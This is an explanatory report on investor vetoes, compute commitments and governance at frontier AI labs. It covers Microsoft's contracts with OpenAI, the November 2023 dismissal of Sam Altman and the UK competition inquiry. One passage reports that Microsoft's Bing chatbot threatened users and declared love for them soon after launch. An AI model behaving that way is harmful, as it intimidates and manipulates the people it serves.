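# Investor vetoes, consent rights and compute dependence at frontier AI labs

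## What rights investors hold in AI labs and how they can limit a lab

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Two of the largest, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have each committed, in a charter or in their legal form, to a public purpose or mission, roughly that advanced AI should benefit humanity. Both have also taken billions of dollars from much bigger technology companies, Microsoft in OpenAI's case and Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Anthropic's. These investors also rent the labs compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI models need), sell the labs' models to their own customers, and build competing models. Their contracts give them a say in some of the labs' decisions, often without a shareholder vote or a board seat.

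### Why labs sell stakes to their suppliers

A lab pays for compute long before customers pay for the model. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue in the first six months of 2025, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which analyzes the company's IPO filing. A year later they were still 55% of revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion. Someone else has to cover the early shortfall, and cloud companies are unusually well placed to do it because much of the money returns to them as payment for computing. Under agreements called compute commitments, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

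Chip companies have similar reasons. Nvidia owns a stake in Anthropic. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes from the lab instead of cash rent (Rijo 2026: *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

These stakes have brought enormous financial returns. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion a little over a year later, Fortune (2026) reported. But the partners also had other reasons to invest. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report that drew on internal documents from three partnerships, found that one cloud company had listed the prospect of a large cloud contract first among its reasons. Others hoped to learn how to build leading models themselves, to see early what data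 centres the next models would need, or to keep an important lab from training only on a competitor's chips. An investor that wants only a return will ask for terms that protect the value of its shares, but one that also wants cloud business and technology will want a say in where the lab runs its models, who may sell them and when they are released.

### The rights, roughly from weakest to strongest

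An *information right* entitles the partner to see the lab's figures or plans. One cloud company in the FTC study received weekly revenue trends and news of its lab's customers. A *consultation right* requires the lab to tell the partner about important decisions and hear its advice, though the lab may ignore that advice. Under at least one of the three partnerships, the cloud company's executives could advise the lab in this way.

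A *board observer* attends board meetings without a vote. In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and it gave up that right in July 2024, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recorded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). A *board seat* carries a vote, but also a director's legal duties to the company. Microsoft's contracts of 2019 and 2021 entitled it to appoint a director of the nonprofit, but it never appointed one.

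A *consent right*, or veto, lets the partner block a specified decision by withholding approval. Consent rights commonly take the form of *investor protections*, the vetoes that minority investors usually hold over decisions such as creating a new class of shares or selling the company. Microsoft's vetoes at OpenAI were mostly of this type. Consent rights can also cover commercial matters, such as whom the lab may work with, and these affect the running of the business much more directly.

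The remaining rights are commercial, and how much they constrain a lab depends on how easily it could replace the partner. *Exclusivity* is a promise to use, supply or license only one partner. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of compute for years. In January 2025, it gave up part of that exclusivity for a *right of first refusal*, which required OpenAI to offer it contracts for new capacity before offering them to other suppliers. A *parity clause* requires the lab to give the partner's platform the same models at the same time as its own service. In at least one partnership that the FTC staff examined, the lab could not release a new model itself until the model was available on the partner's cloud.

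A *licence* lets the partner use the lab's technology, and a broad one makes the lab partly replaceable. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI vanished, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

Finally, a partner can *provide funding only if the lab meets a condition*. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for compute capacity. A lab that has budgeted for the next installment has a strong reason to meet the milestone.

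Two more terms recur in these deals. *Non-voting shares* carry a financial interest but no vote; Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting class as primarily "strategic business partners". A *side letter* is a separate agreement that gives one investor rights that aren't in the main investment documents. Google and Anthropic signed one in 2022, and the CMA learned of it only while examining Amazon's deal with Anthropic, according to the law firm Weil.

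### Four ways a right changes a decision

The plainest is refusal: the lab asks, the partner says no, and the plan stops there.

A partner can also consent in exchange for something unrelated to the veto. For example, a partner with a veto over new share classes, meant to protect it from dilution, may ask for a longer licence when the lab needs a new share class. OpenAI made a similar complaint to the CMA, saying that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain influence elsewhere. The published decision omits the details. The CMA classed the right as an ordinary investor protection but considered that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

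Anticipation leaves the least evidence, because people at the lab who expect an objection drop the idea before they write it down. The CMA's finding that Microsoft's hold over compute might affect OpenAI's incentives to act independently concerns this kind of effect. Its decision also describes a case that could be any of the three. In early 2023 OpenAI raised with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a software developer that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA removed the surrounding detail at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft refused, asked too much, or had nothing to do with it.

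Finally, the partner can withdraw money, computing or staff. Google may defer part of the funding it has offered Anthropic if the lab misses revenue targets. A cloud company can decline to build anything beyond what it has already promised. Some partners place their own engineers inside the lab and can recall them. A partner can also try to hire the lab's employees, as Microsoft did when it offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. As the CMA observed, a lab can depend so heavily on one investor's money that the investor has influence without any formal right.

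### An invented example

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year after paying for its compute. Cloudco owns 10% of the shares, all non-voting, and supplies 70% of the compute. Fundco holds 30% of the votes and supplies no compute. Founders and staff hold the other 70% of the votes. The lab wants to sell its model through a rival of Cloudco, in a deal worth $1 billion to the lab, and both investors object.

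Fundco can force a vote on the question, but it would lose 70 to 30. It can also refuse to buy more shares, though the lab already has the money from Fundco's last purchase.

Cloudco has no vote, but its supply contract with the lab is about to expire. If Cloudco does not renew, and the lab's earnings fall in proportion to its compute, the lab loses money at a rate of $7 billion a year. Finding replacement capacity takes six months, so the total loss is $3.5 billion. The lab's $1 billion gain from the deal is about 29% of that loss, so the lab does better to drop the deal if it thinks the chance of non-renewal is above 29%. Cloudco could instead agree to the deal in return for $400 million in higher prices. The lab would keep $600 million and probably accept.

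The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the lab could replace the capacity in one month, it would lose less than $600 million and should go ahead even if it knew that Cloudco would leave. If the contract still had five years to run, Cloudco could threaten only the lab's growth. Cloudco would also lose a large customer by leaving, so its threat is believable only if it can find another use for the chips. One cloud company in the FTC study thought it could resell the capacity it built for its lab or use it internally, which is some evidence that this is possible. Fundco has more power than Cloudco on some questions. For example, if a sale of the whole company needed 75% of the votes, Fundco could block it with its 30%, but Cloudco could not.

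### What mission-protecting structures can do about a signed contract

Labs have adopted legal forms meant to stop investors' interests from displacing the mission. Under *nonprofit control*, a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, governs the for-profit company that investors hold stakes in. OpenAI adopted this structure in 2019. Until 2025 it also had a *capped profit*, which limited investors' returns and gave any excess to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, change the strategy or turn down a new investor.

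A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance several interests. Anthropic lists these as its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. Directors may therefore choose a less profitable course for the sake of the mission. But the duty to balance doesn't specify how much weight the mission gets, so a board that gave it little weight would be hard to fault.

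In a *trust* arrangement, trustees without a financial stake choose directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, but it has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

All three forms determine who decides for the lab or what those people must consider. None of them cancels a contract, because a contract binds the company regardless of who sits on its board. For example, Zinner reported that Anthropic can end its compute agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it. If the trust installed new directors and they decided to train models more slowly for safety, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments as the suppliers delivered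 the capacity. The new directors could try to renegotiate the contracts, wait for them to expire, or break them and pay damages. They could also refuse to sign new ones.

A lab can protect its mission most easily before it signs contracts with investors. OpenAI did this to some extent. Its licence to Microsoft excluded certain intellectual property relating to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Unlike a duty on the lab's own directors, such an exclusion binds the partner.

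### Influence and control in UK law

UK merger law, which has the most developed vocabulary for this kind of power, recognises three levels of control over a company. *Material influence* is the ability to affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals, without being able to determine it. *De facto control* is the ability to determine policy without holding a majority of votes. *Legal control* comes with a controlling interest. The CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" between the first two levels. The levels matter because the CMA can review a deal when an investor first reaches one of them and again when the investor moves up to a higher one.

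Neither material influence nor de facto control requires a large shareholding. Weil concluded from the CMA's decisions that an exclusive supply contract that locks in an AI developer could be enough for material influence. Law firm commentary is more cautious about de facto control. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* treats being the exclusive or near-exclusive supplier of a key input as one factor that may count towards it. The outcomes of the five AI cases summarised in WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* fit this view. Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral, where it owned less than 1% and supplied a modest share of the compute. Google had invested billions in Anthropic but had no material influence over it either, because its shares had no votes, it was not the main compute supplier and it had no exclusive right to distribute the models. At OpenAI, where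 Microsoft had long been the exclusive supplier, the CMA found a high degree of material influence but not de facto control.

The test for material influence is whether an investor is able to influence a company's policy, so a regulator can find it without identifying a decision that the investor changed. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, so how long a lab tests a model before release, or whether it publishes its safety research, is relevant only so far as it affects commercial strategy.

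### The case for investor rights

There are good reasons to grant these rights. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2025 but could not appoint any directors. Without vetoes, an investor in that position could not stop the lab from issuing shares that rank ahead of its own or selling the business at a low price. A cloud company that builds data centres for one customer also risks losing that customer before it has recovered the cost of building them. Minimum spending commitments and exclusivity terms reduce that risk.

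A lab may also need investors' money to pursue its mission. Anthropic could not have paid its compute bill from sales in early 2025, and a lab that cannot afford to train leading models will have trouble ensuring that such models benefit humanity. The CMA had concerns about these partnerships but also credited them with giving developers access to scarce inputs and bringing models to market faster.

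This is a persuasive argument for outside capital but a weaker defence of any particular clause, because the lab might have been able to raise the money from someone who was not also its supplier and competitor. The biggest labs can now do this more easily. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share and sold about 956 million new shares, raising roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Even so, seven of its suppliers agreed to buy another $26.0 billion of stock at the offering price, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Rights that a lab granted when it was short of money can also remain in force long after the shortage has ended.

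### Three questions

Much of the evidence is out of public reach. When Anthropic filed its contracts with its share offering, it blacked out the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the capacity units behind Amazon's, as Rijo noted, and the CMA's decision on Microsoft has gaps at many of the most interesting points. Published terms show what a partner was entitled to do. For what it did, one has to turn to sworn testimony, to press reports, or to inference from the order of events, and these deserve different degrees of trust. With that in mind, there are three things to ask about any such partnership:

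1. What could the partner do on paper?
2. Which decision of the lab did that power touch?
3. What evidence shows that it changed the decision?

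## Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

Microsoft made each of its three main investments in OpenAI under a pair of contracts. A partnership agreement, or from 2023 a company agreement, covered ownership: what Microsoft paid, what it could earn and what it could vote on. A joint development and commercialisation agreement (JDCA) covered the technology and the computing. Apart from a cap on returns, the ownership terms look fairly ordinary for a large minority investor. The JDCAs look unusual, and they gave Microsoft much of its hold on OpenAI's business.

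The CMA read these contracts for its merger inquiry but deleted many of the details before publishing its decision. Some of those details have since become public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. Musk accused the lab of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. His claim against Microsoft failed in May 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), but by then the case had put hundreds of emails, texts and depositions on the public record. The exhibits also included the companies' 36-page contract of 2019, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

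### What each investment added

Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with discounted computing since 2016, mostly for the publicity. In 2017 it turned down a request for much more because its cloud executives thought the cost made the deal a "non-starter", according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest.

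*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), a ruling in Musk's case, sets out the July 2019 terms. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new capped-profit subsidiary. It agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and became the exclusive cloud supplier to both the subsidiary and the nonprofit. It also received an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one OpenAI model, which OpenAI could not make open source during that year.

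The CMA describes the 2019 terms more broadly, saying that Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership. That is hard to reconcile with a one-year licence to a single model, and neither description fully fits what happened next. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. Altman texted him that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but that OpenAI remained free to release its work and would go on selling access to the model. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes the exchange among its exhibits.

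In March 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion. In the amended JDCA, Microsoft promised OpenAI more supercomputing capacity and gained wider commercial rights. OpenAI also gained permission to commercialise something itself, but the CMA redacted what. OpenAI does not seem to have bargained very hard. A month before signing, Altman told Microsoft's team that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them "a bunch of money". The investment became public only in January 2023, so for almost two years outsiders assessing the partnership knew about only a third of the money Microsoft had invested.

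The January 2023 round was much larger, at $10 billion. It came with more supercomputers, broader rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and a new JDCA that was to run for about eight years, until 2030.

| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Maximum return | $20 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |
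| Maximum as a multiple | 20 | 6 | 6 at first |
| Technology rights | One model, exclusively, for one year | Wider commercial rights | Wider again, until 2030 |
| Right to appoint a director of the nonprofit | Yes, never used | Yes, never used | No |

### The capped return

The three maximums add up to $92 billion, the total that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's board in a January 2023 memo. OpenAI had presented the cap as a protection for its mission. In July 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, pointed out that the cap was higher than the value of 90% of public companies and said she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

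Hood also noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing than from the investment. The cap limited only the return on the investment, not the cloud revenue.

The 20% annual increase weakened the cap further because the nonprofit would have to wait longer for its share of the excess. Gonzalez Rogers applies the increase to the $60 billion from the 2023 round. Musk's lawyer applied it to the whole $92 billion at trial, and Nadella confirmed the memo's figures, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. Four increases would raise Microsoft's maximum to about $191 billion on the lawyer's reading and about $156 billion on the judge's.

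David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before every holder reached its maximum. Microsoft would receive about a third of that. The nonprofit's allotment was $6.08 billion, or 2.2%, and it would get the remainder only after everyone else had been paid in full (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Although Schizer was a witness for one side, his arithmetic follows from the contract. Nadella answered that the return could just as easily have been zero, which was a fair description of the risk in 2019 and still partly true in 2023.

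OpenAI's investors had also accepted that they might never see a profit. The term sheet that Altman circulated in 2018 put the mission ahead of any obligation to make money and left OpenAI free to reinvest all its cash. OpenAI put similar wording at the top of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which it drew up for a related company three months after Microsoft's $10 billion arrived. This wording lets directors spend money on research instead of paying investors, but it did not release OpenAI from its duties under the JDCA to hand over technology and buy compute.

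### The licence, the disclosure duty and the embedded staff

Microsoft's exclusive licence prevented other companies, such as Amazon and Google, from obtaining a similar one. Unusually for an exclusive licence, OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. Microsoft and OpenAI could both sell products built on the same models, and they competed for some of the same customers.

The 2023 terms probably kept the licence's exclusion for AGI. The CMA lists AGI among the exclusions in the 2023 agreement, and Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reported that Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI technology only in the 2025 restructuring. According to Luciano-Adams, however, Musk's lawyer suggested in court that the 2023 terms had removed the exclusion.

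OpenAI had to disclose technology to Microsoft so that Microsoft could understand what it had licensed, although the CMA redacts the details. Nadella explained at trial that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, so it was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and wanted to keep learning while it did so. In an internal email of April 2022, he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

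Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and would later be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees. Luciano-Adams instead reports that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would work for Microsoft. These employees had no formal power over OpenAI's decisions, but their presence made it harder for OpenAI to keep a technical advance from Microsoft. It also gave Microsoft people who could continue some of the work if the relationship ended.

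Nadella told jurors that Microsoft's arrangements with OpenAI gave it broad access to the technology but not operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). The CMA's account of the contracts supports him on research, since OpenAI decided which models to develop and what to study. The picture is less clear on the use and sale of finished models, because two relevant sentences in the CMA's published decision are incomplete. One begins "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models" and the other "Any use of OpenAI's IP", and the rest of each is missing.

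### The board seat that Microsoft never took

Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director of the nonprofit. The 2023 agreements dropped it, even though Microsoft was investing more than three times as much as in the previous rounds combined. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft did not want a board seat.

There are plausible reasons for this. A Microsoft appointee would have had one vote on a board whose legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and would have had to step back from decisions in which Microsoft had an interest. The appointment would also have attracted scrutiny from competition regulators, and Microsoft could get most of what it wanted commercially through the JDCA.

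Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the company had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. A Microsoft director could not have outvoted the others, but would probably have known that trouble was coming.

### "Major decisions": a veto or a voice?

Accounts of this right differ. Piedmont Exedra reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had obtained a right to participate in "major decisions" that affected the commercialisation of OpenAI's technology, which sounds like a right to be consulted. GeekWire reported a stronger right, based on an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019. According to the memo, Microsoft had to approve "Major Decisions", such as restructuring the company, paying money out to the partners, merging or dissolving.

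GeekWire also explains that a major decision needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors), counted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, which implies that the others had contributed only about $176 million combined. Microsoft could therefore give or withhold the limited partners' consent on its own, so it had a veto without the contract having to name it as the holder of one.

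This right was a veto over structural decisions. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who handled corporate deals, confirmed in a deposition that it covered turning OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. He also testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and no role on OpenAI's board. The two statements are compatible, since a merger can require an investor's approval even if the investor has no role on the board.

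The commercial decisions in Nadella's testimony probably fell under a separate right in the JDCA. The CMA discusses "consent provisions" in its analysis of intellectual property and commercialisation, separately from its discussion of investors' votes. It deletes what the provisions covered and most of what it found about their use, but parts of three examples remain. One is the abandoned collaboration with a software developer that competed with Microsoft. In another, Apple approached OpenAI in early 2023 about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft "seems to have been content" for the two to make a deal. In the third, OpenAI decided in late 2024 not to pursue something that the published text does not identify. The CMA's choice to record Microsoft's view of the Apple deal suggests that this view mattered, but it is impossible to tell whether Microsoft's consent was legally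 necessary.

The CMA described Microsoft's formal governance rights as "generally limited to typical financial investor protections". That is accurate for the voting rights, since a veto over mergers or restructuring is a typical investor protection. But "generally" allows for exceptions, and the CMA goes on to say that Microsoft "does however enjoy a right", with the rest of the sentence redacted. The CMA also saw evidence from the months before the 2023 agreements that Microsoft used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy, but it redacted what Microsoft did.

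Microsoft's right to approve changes to OpenAI's corporate structure was an ordinary investor protection. At most companies such changes are a matter of tax and financing, but at OpenAI they could decide whether a nonprofit stayed in charge. In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a restructuring plan that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit from formal control. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Microsoft blocked or demanded this, and the nonprofit remained in control after the 2023 investment. Still, anyone at OpenAI who wanted to change who governed the lab had to persuade Microsoft as well as the nonprofit's board. This power became much more important in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its conversion.

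### The revenue target of 2022

The best evidence that Microsoft changed OpenAI's behaviour in these years concerns a revenue target tied to Microsoft's next investment, rather than any of the rights above. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in notes at the time that the most cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to hit the target to justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman told her the same thing. OpenAI expanded its sales operation and built up its corporate business.

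This sworn testimony, backed by notes from the time, connects Microsoft's demand to a decision. Its weakness is that Murati heard of the demand from Altman, who may have found it useful to attribute his own target to an investor. Still, a lab that expected to run out of money for computing had strong reason to take such a message seriously, regardless of the priorities in its charter.

Nadella's texts about ChatGPT are weaker evidence of Microsoft's influence. In January 2023 he asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for the chatbot. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but was flexible, and asked what Nadella preferred. Nadella replied that sooner was best. OpenAI announced the paid version on 1 February, about when Altman had already planned to. The texts show that Altman was willing to let Microsoft influence the launch date, but not that Microsoft changed it.

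### Safety review, the India test and the Bing launch

In October 2015 Altman proposed to his co-founder Musk that OpenAI have a safety board to serve as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft to review new models for major risks before public release.

Microsoft bypassed the safety board at least once. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. He later corrected himself, saying that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version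 of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests in advance but had approved them afterwards. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the lapse from an employee in a hallway, after a long meeting of OpenAI's board at which nobody had mentioned it.

The disagreement over the Bing chatbot's launch in February 2023 was more public. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly because it was concerned that the model needed more training and might give inaccurate or bizarre answers. Microsoft went ahead, and within days users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or declared its love. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. It said publicly that very long sessions confused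 the model and that it could find such problems only by testing with real users. Shaw said in 2024 that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the release.

The India episode is better documented than the Bing one because Microsoft eventually confirmed the central fact. The account of OpenAI's warnings about Bing relies on anonymous sources, and OpenAI could have warned Microsoft without objecting to the launch. It may also have had a right to stop the launch and chosen not to use it.

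Both cases point to a problem with the licence, which let Microsoft give the public access to OpenAI's model on Microsoft's schedule. Neither shows Microsoft overruling OpenAI on the release of OpenAI's own products, but a lab can be careful with its own launches and still lose control of the timing. The joint board was supposed to prevent this, but it was a weak safeguard because its review could take place after the test.

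Oversight was also weak for reasons other than Microsoft. Two of the nonprofit's directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, although no contract with Microsoft prevented Altman from telling them.

### Limits on releasing open-weight models

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement under which OpenAI can release open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download and run) that meet certain capability criteria (OpenAI, 2025). The companies presented this as a change, so some restriction presumably existed before.

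Other evidence supports this. The 2019 agreement prohibited open-sourcing the licensed model for a year. The CMA's truncated sentence about what neither company could do with OpenAI's models might concern open release, but it could equally concern something else. Microsoft also had a clear commercial reason to oppose open release. If anyone could download OpenAI's best model, Amazon and Google could offer it to their customers, and Microsoft's exclusive licence would be worth very little.

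But the restriction was not a complete ban. OpenAI published the full version of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019, four months after Microsoft's first investment, and the speech recognition model Whisper in 2022. In August 2025, almost three months before the new agreement, it released two open-weight language models. Either these models fell outside the restriction or Microsoft consented to their release. A requirement for Microsoft's consent to release the more valuable models would fit all of these facts, but this is an inference.

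OpenAI was moving away from openness before Microsoft's first big investment. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. In March 2018, more than a year before the investment, Scott read OpenAI's plans for a commercial venture and wondered whether its donors knew that their money might help build a "closed, for profit thing". Microsoft's contracts did not start this shift, but they gave OpenAI a paying partner with a strong interest in its continuing.

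## The firing of Sam Altman and the UK inquiry into Microsoft's control

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent used the strongest power they had and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and most of them left the board. Microsoft had no vote in either decision, but it helped bring about the reversal. Less than three weeks later, the CMA opened an inquiry into how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI. The question came up again in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where several of the people involved testified.

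### Five days in November

At the start of the month, the board had three employees (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but the idea wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", as he put it in an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The CMA found that the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft.

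At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman he was fired and announced it publicly. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, had phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The board also removed Brockman as a director. He, the head of research and a handful of other researchers resigned from the company within hours. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too, according to court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed.

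Early on Saturday Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and planned to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the staff's pay and unvested shares.

The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that they held a call with Anthropic's leaders over the weekend about a deal in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were more receptive. The proposal soon failed because of practical obstacles that he could not name. Microsoft might have been able to block it, since its 2019 terms gave it a say over mergers, but the talks seem to have ended before anyone raised the question.

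On Sunday Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new AI research lab at Microsoft. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a public letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. On Tuesday morning Scott publicly confirmed for the first time that Microsoft would hire anyone from OpenAI, so the staff had been treating those jobs as available before then.

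Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board on 29 November. In a statement that Microsoft (2023) published on its blog, Altman said he looked forward to returning "with the new board and w satya's support".

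### What Microsoft had in place of a vote

Toner gave the most direct evidence of Microsoft's effect on the board. According to Luciano-Adams, she testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said the offer made the employees' threat to leave more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner lost her own seat in the reversal and had some reason to blame an outsider for it. But the CMA, which read both companies' internal documents, similarly concluded that without Microsoft's active support, Altman "may not have been reinstated".

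Microsoft's other ties to OpenAI made the offer unusually credible. Staff who resigned would normally forfeit their unvested shares, leave the models behind and need months to find enough chips to train new ones. Microsoft had budgeted to make up for the lost shares. It already ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, and it had a licence to most of the technology. Few other employers could have let the team continue much the same work.

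The licence also weakened the board's most drastic option, which was to let the company fall apart. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, though Sutskever disagreed. Her argument is strongest if the technology and the team disperse. If both moved to Microsoft, the same research would continue inside a company that had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Nadella had said of OpenAI in a podcast interview that "we are below them, above them and around them". He explained at trial that he meant the technology, and that if OpenAI imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

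There is less evidence about computing. Neither the texts that GeekWire published nor the readable parts of the CMA's decision contain a threat by Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's computing supply. But Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider, so any new chief executive would have depended on its goodwill even without a threat.

Microsoft also had a lot to lose. Nadella testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. In his deposition he called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing" and said the worst outcome would have been for its members to join competitors. He may well have mainly wanted to protect Microsoft's investment, but the offer put the same pressure on the directors.

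### Loyalty, money and the board's silence

Some of the pressure would have existed without Microsoft. Senior researchers resigned on the first day, before Nadella texted Altman his idea. OpenAI's staff and executives organised the letter themselves. The CMA gave this considerable weight and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events".

Employees also had money at stake. Press reports at the time described a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ruined the sale. Anyone who hoped to sell therefore had a reason to want Altman back. This motive is hard to separate from loyalty because either could lead an employee to sign the letter. Sutskever said that he had not worried about losing his own equity, but he had helped dismiss Altman, so his account is poor evidence of what motivated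 other staff. Money was probably also part of the appeal of Microsoft's offer, if employees expected the company to replace what they would lose by leaving OpenAI.

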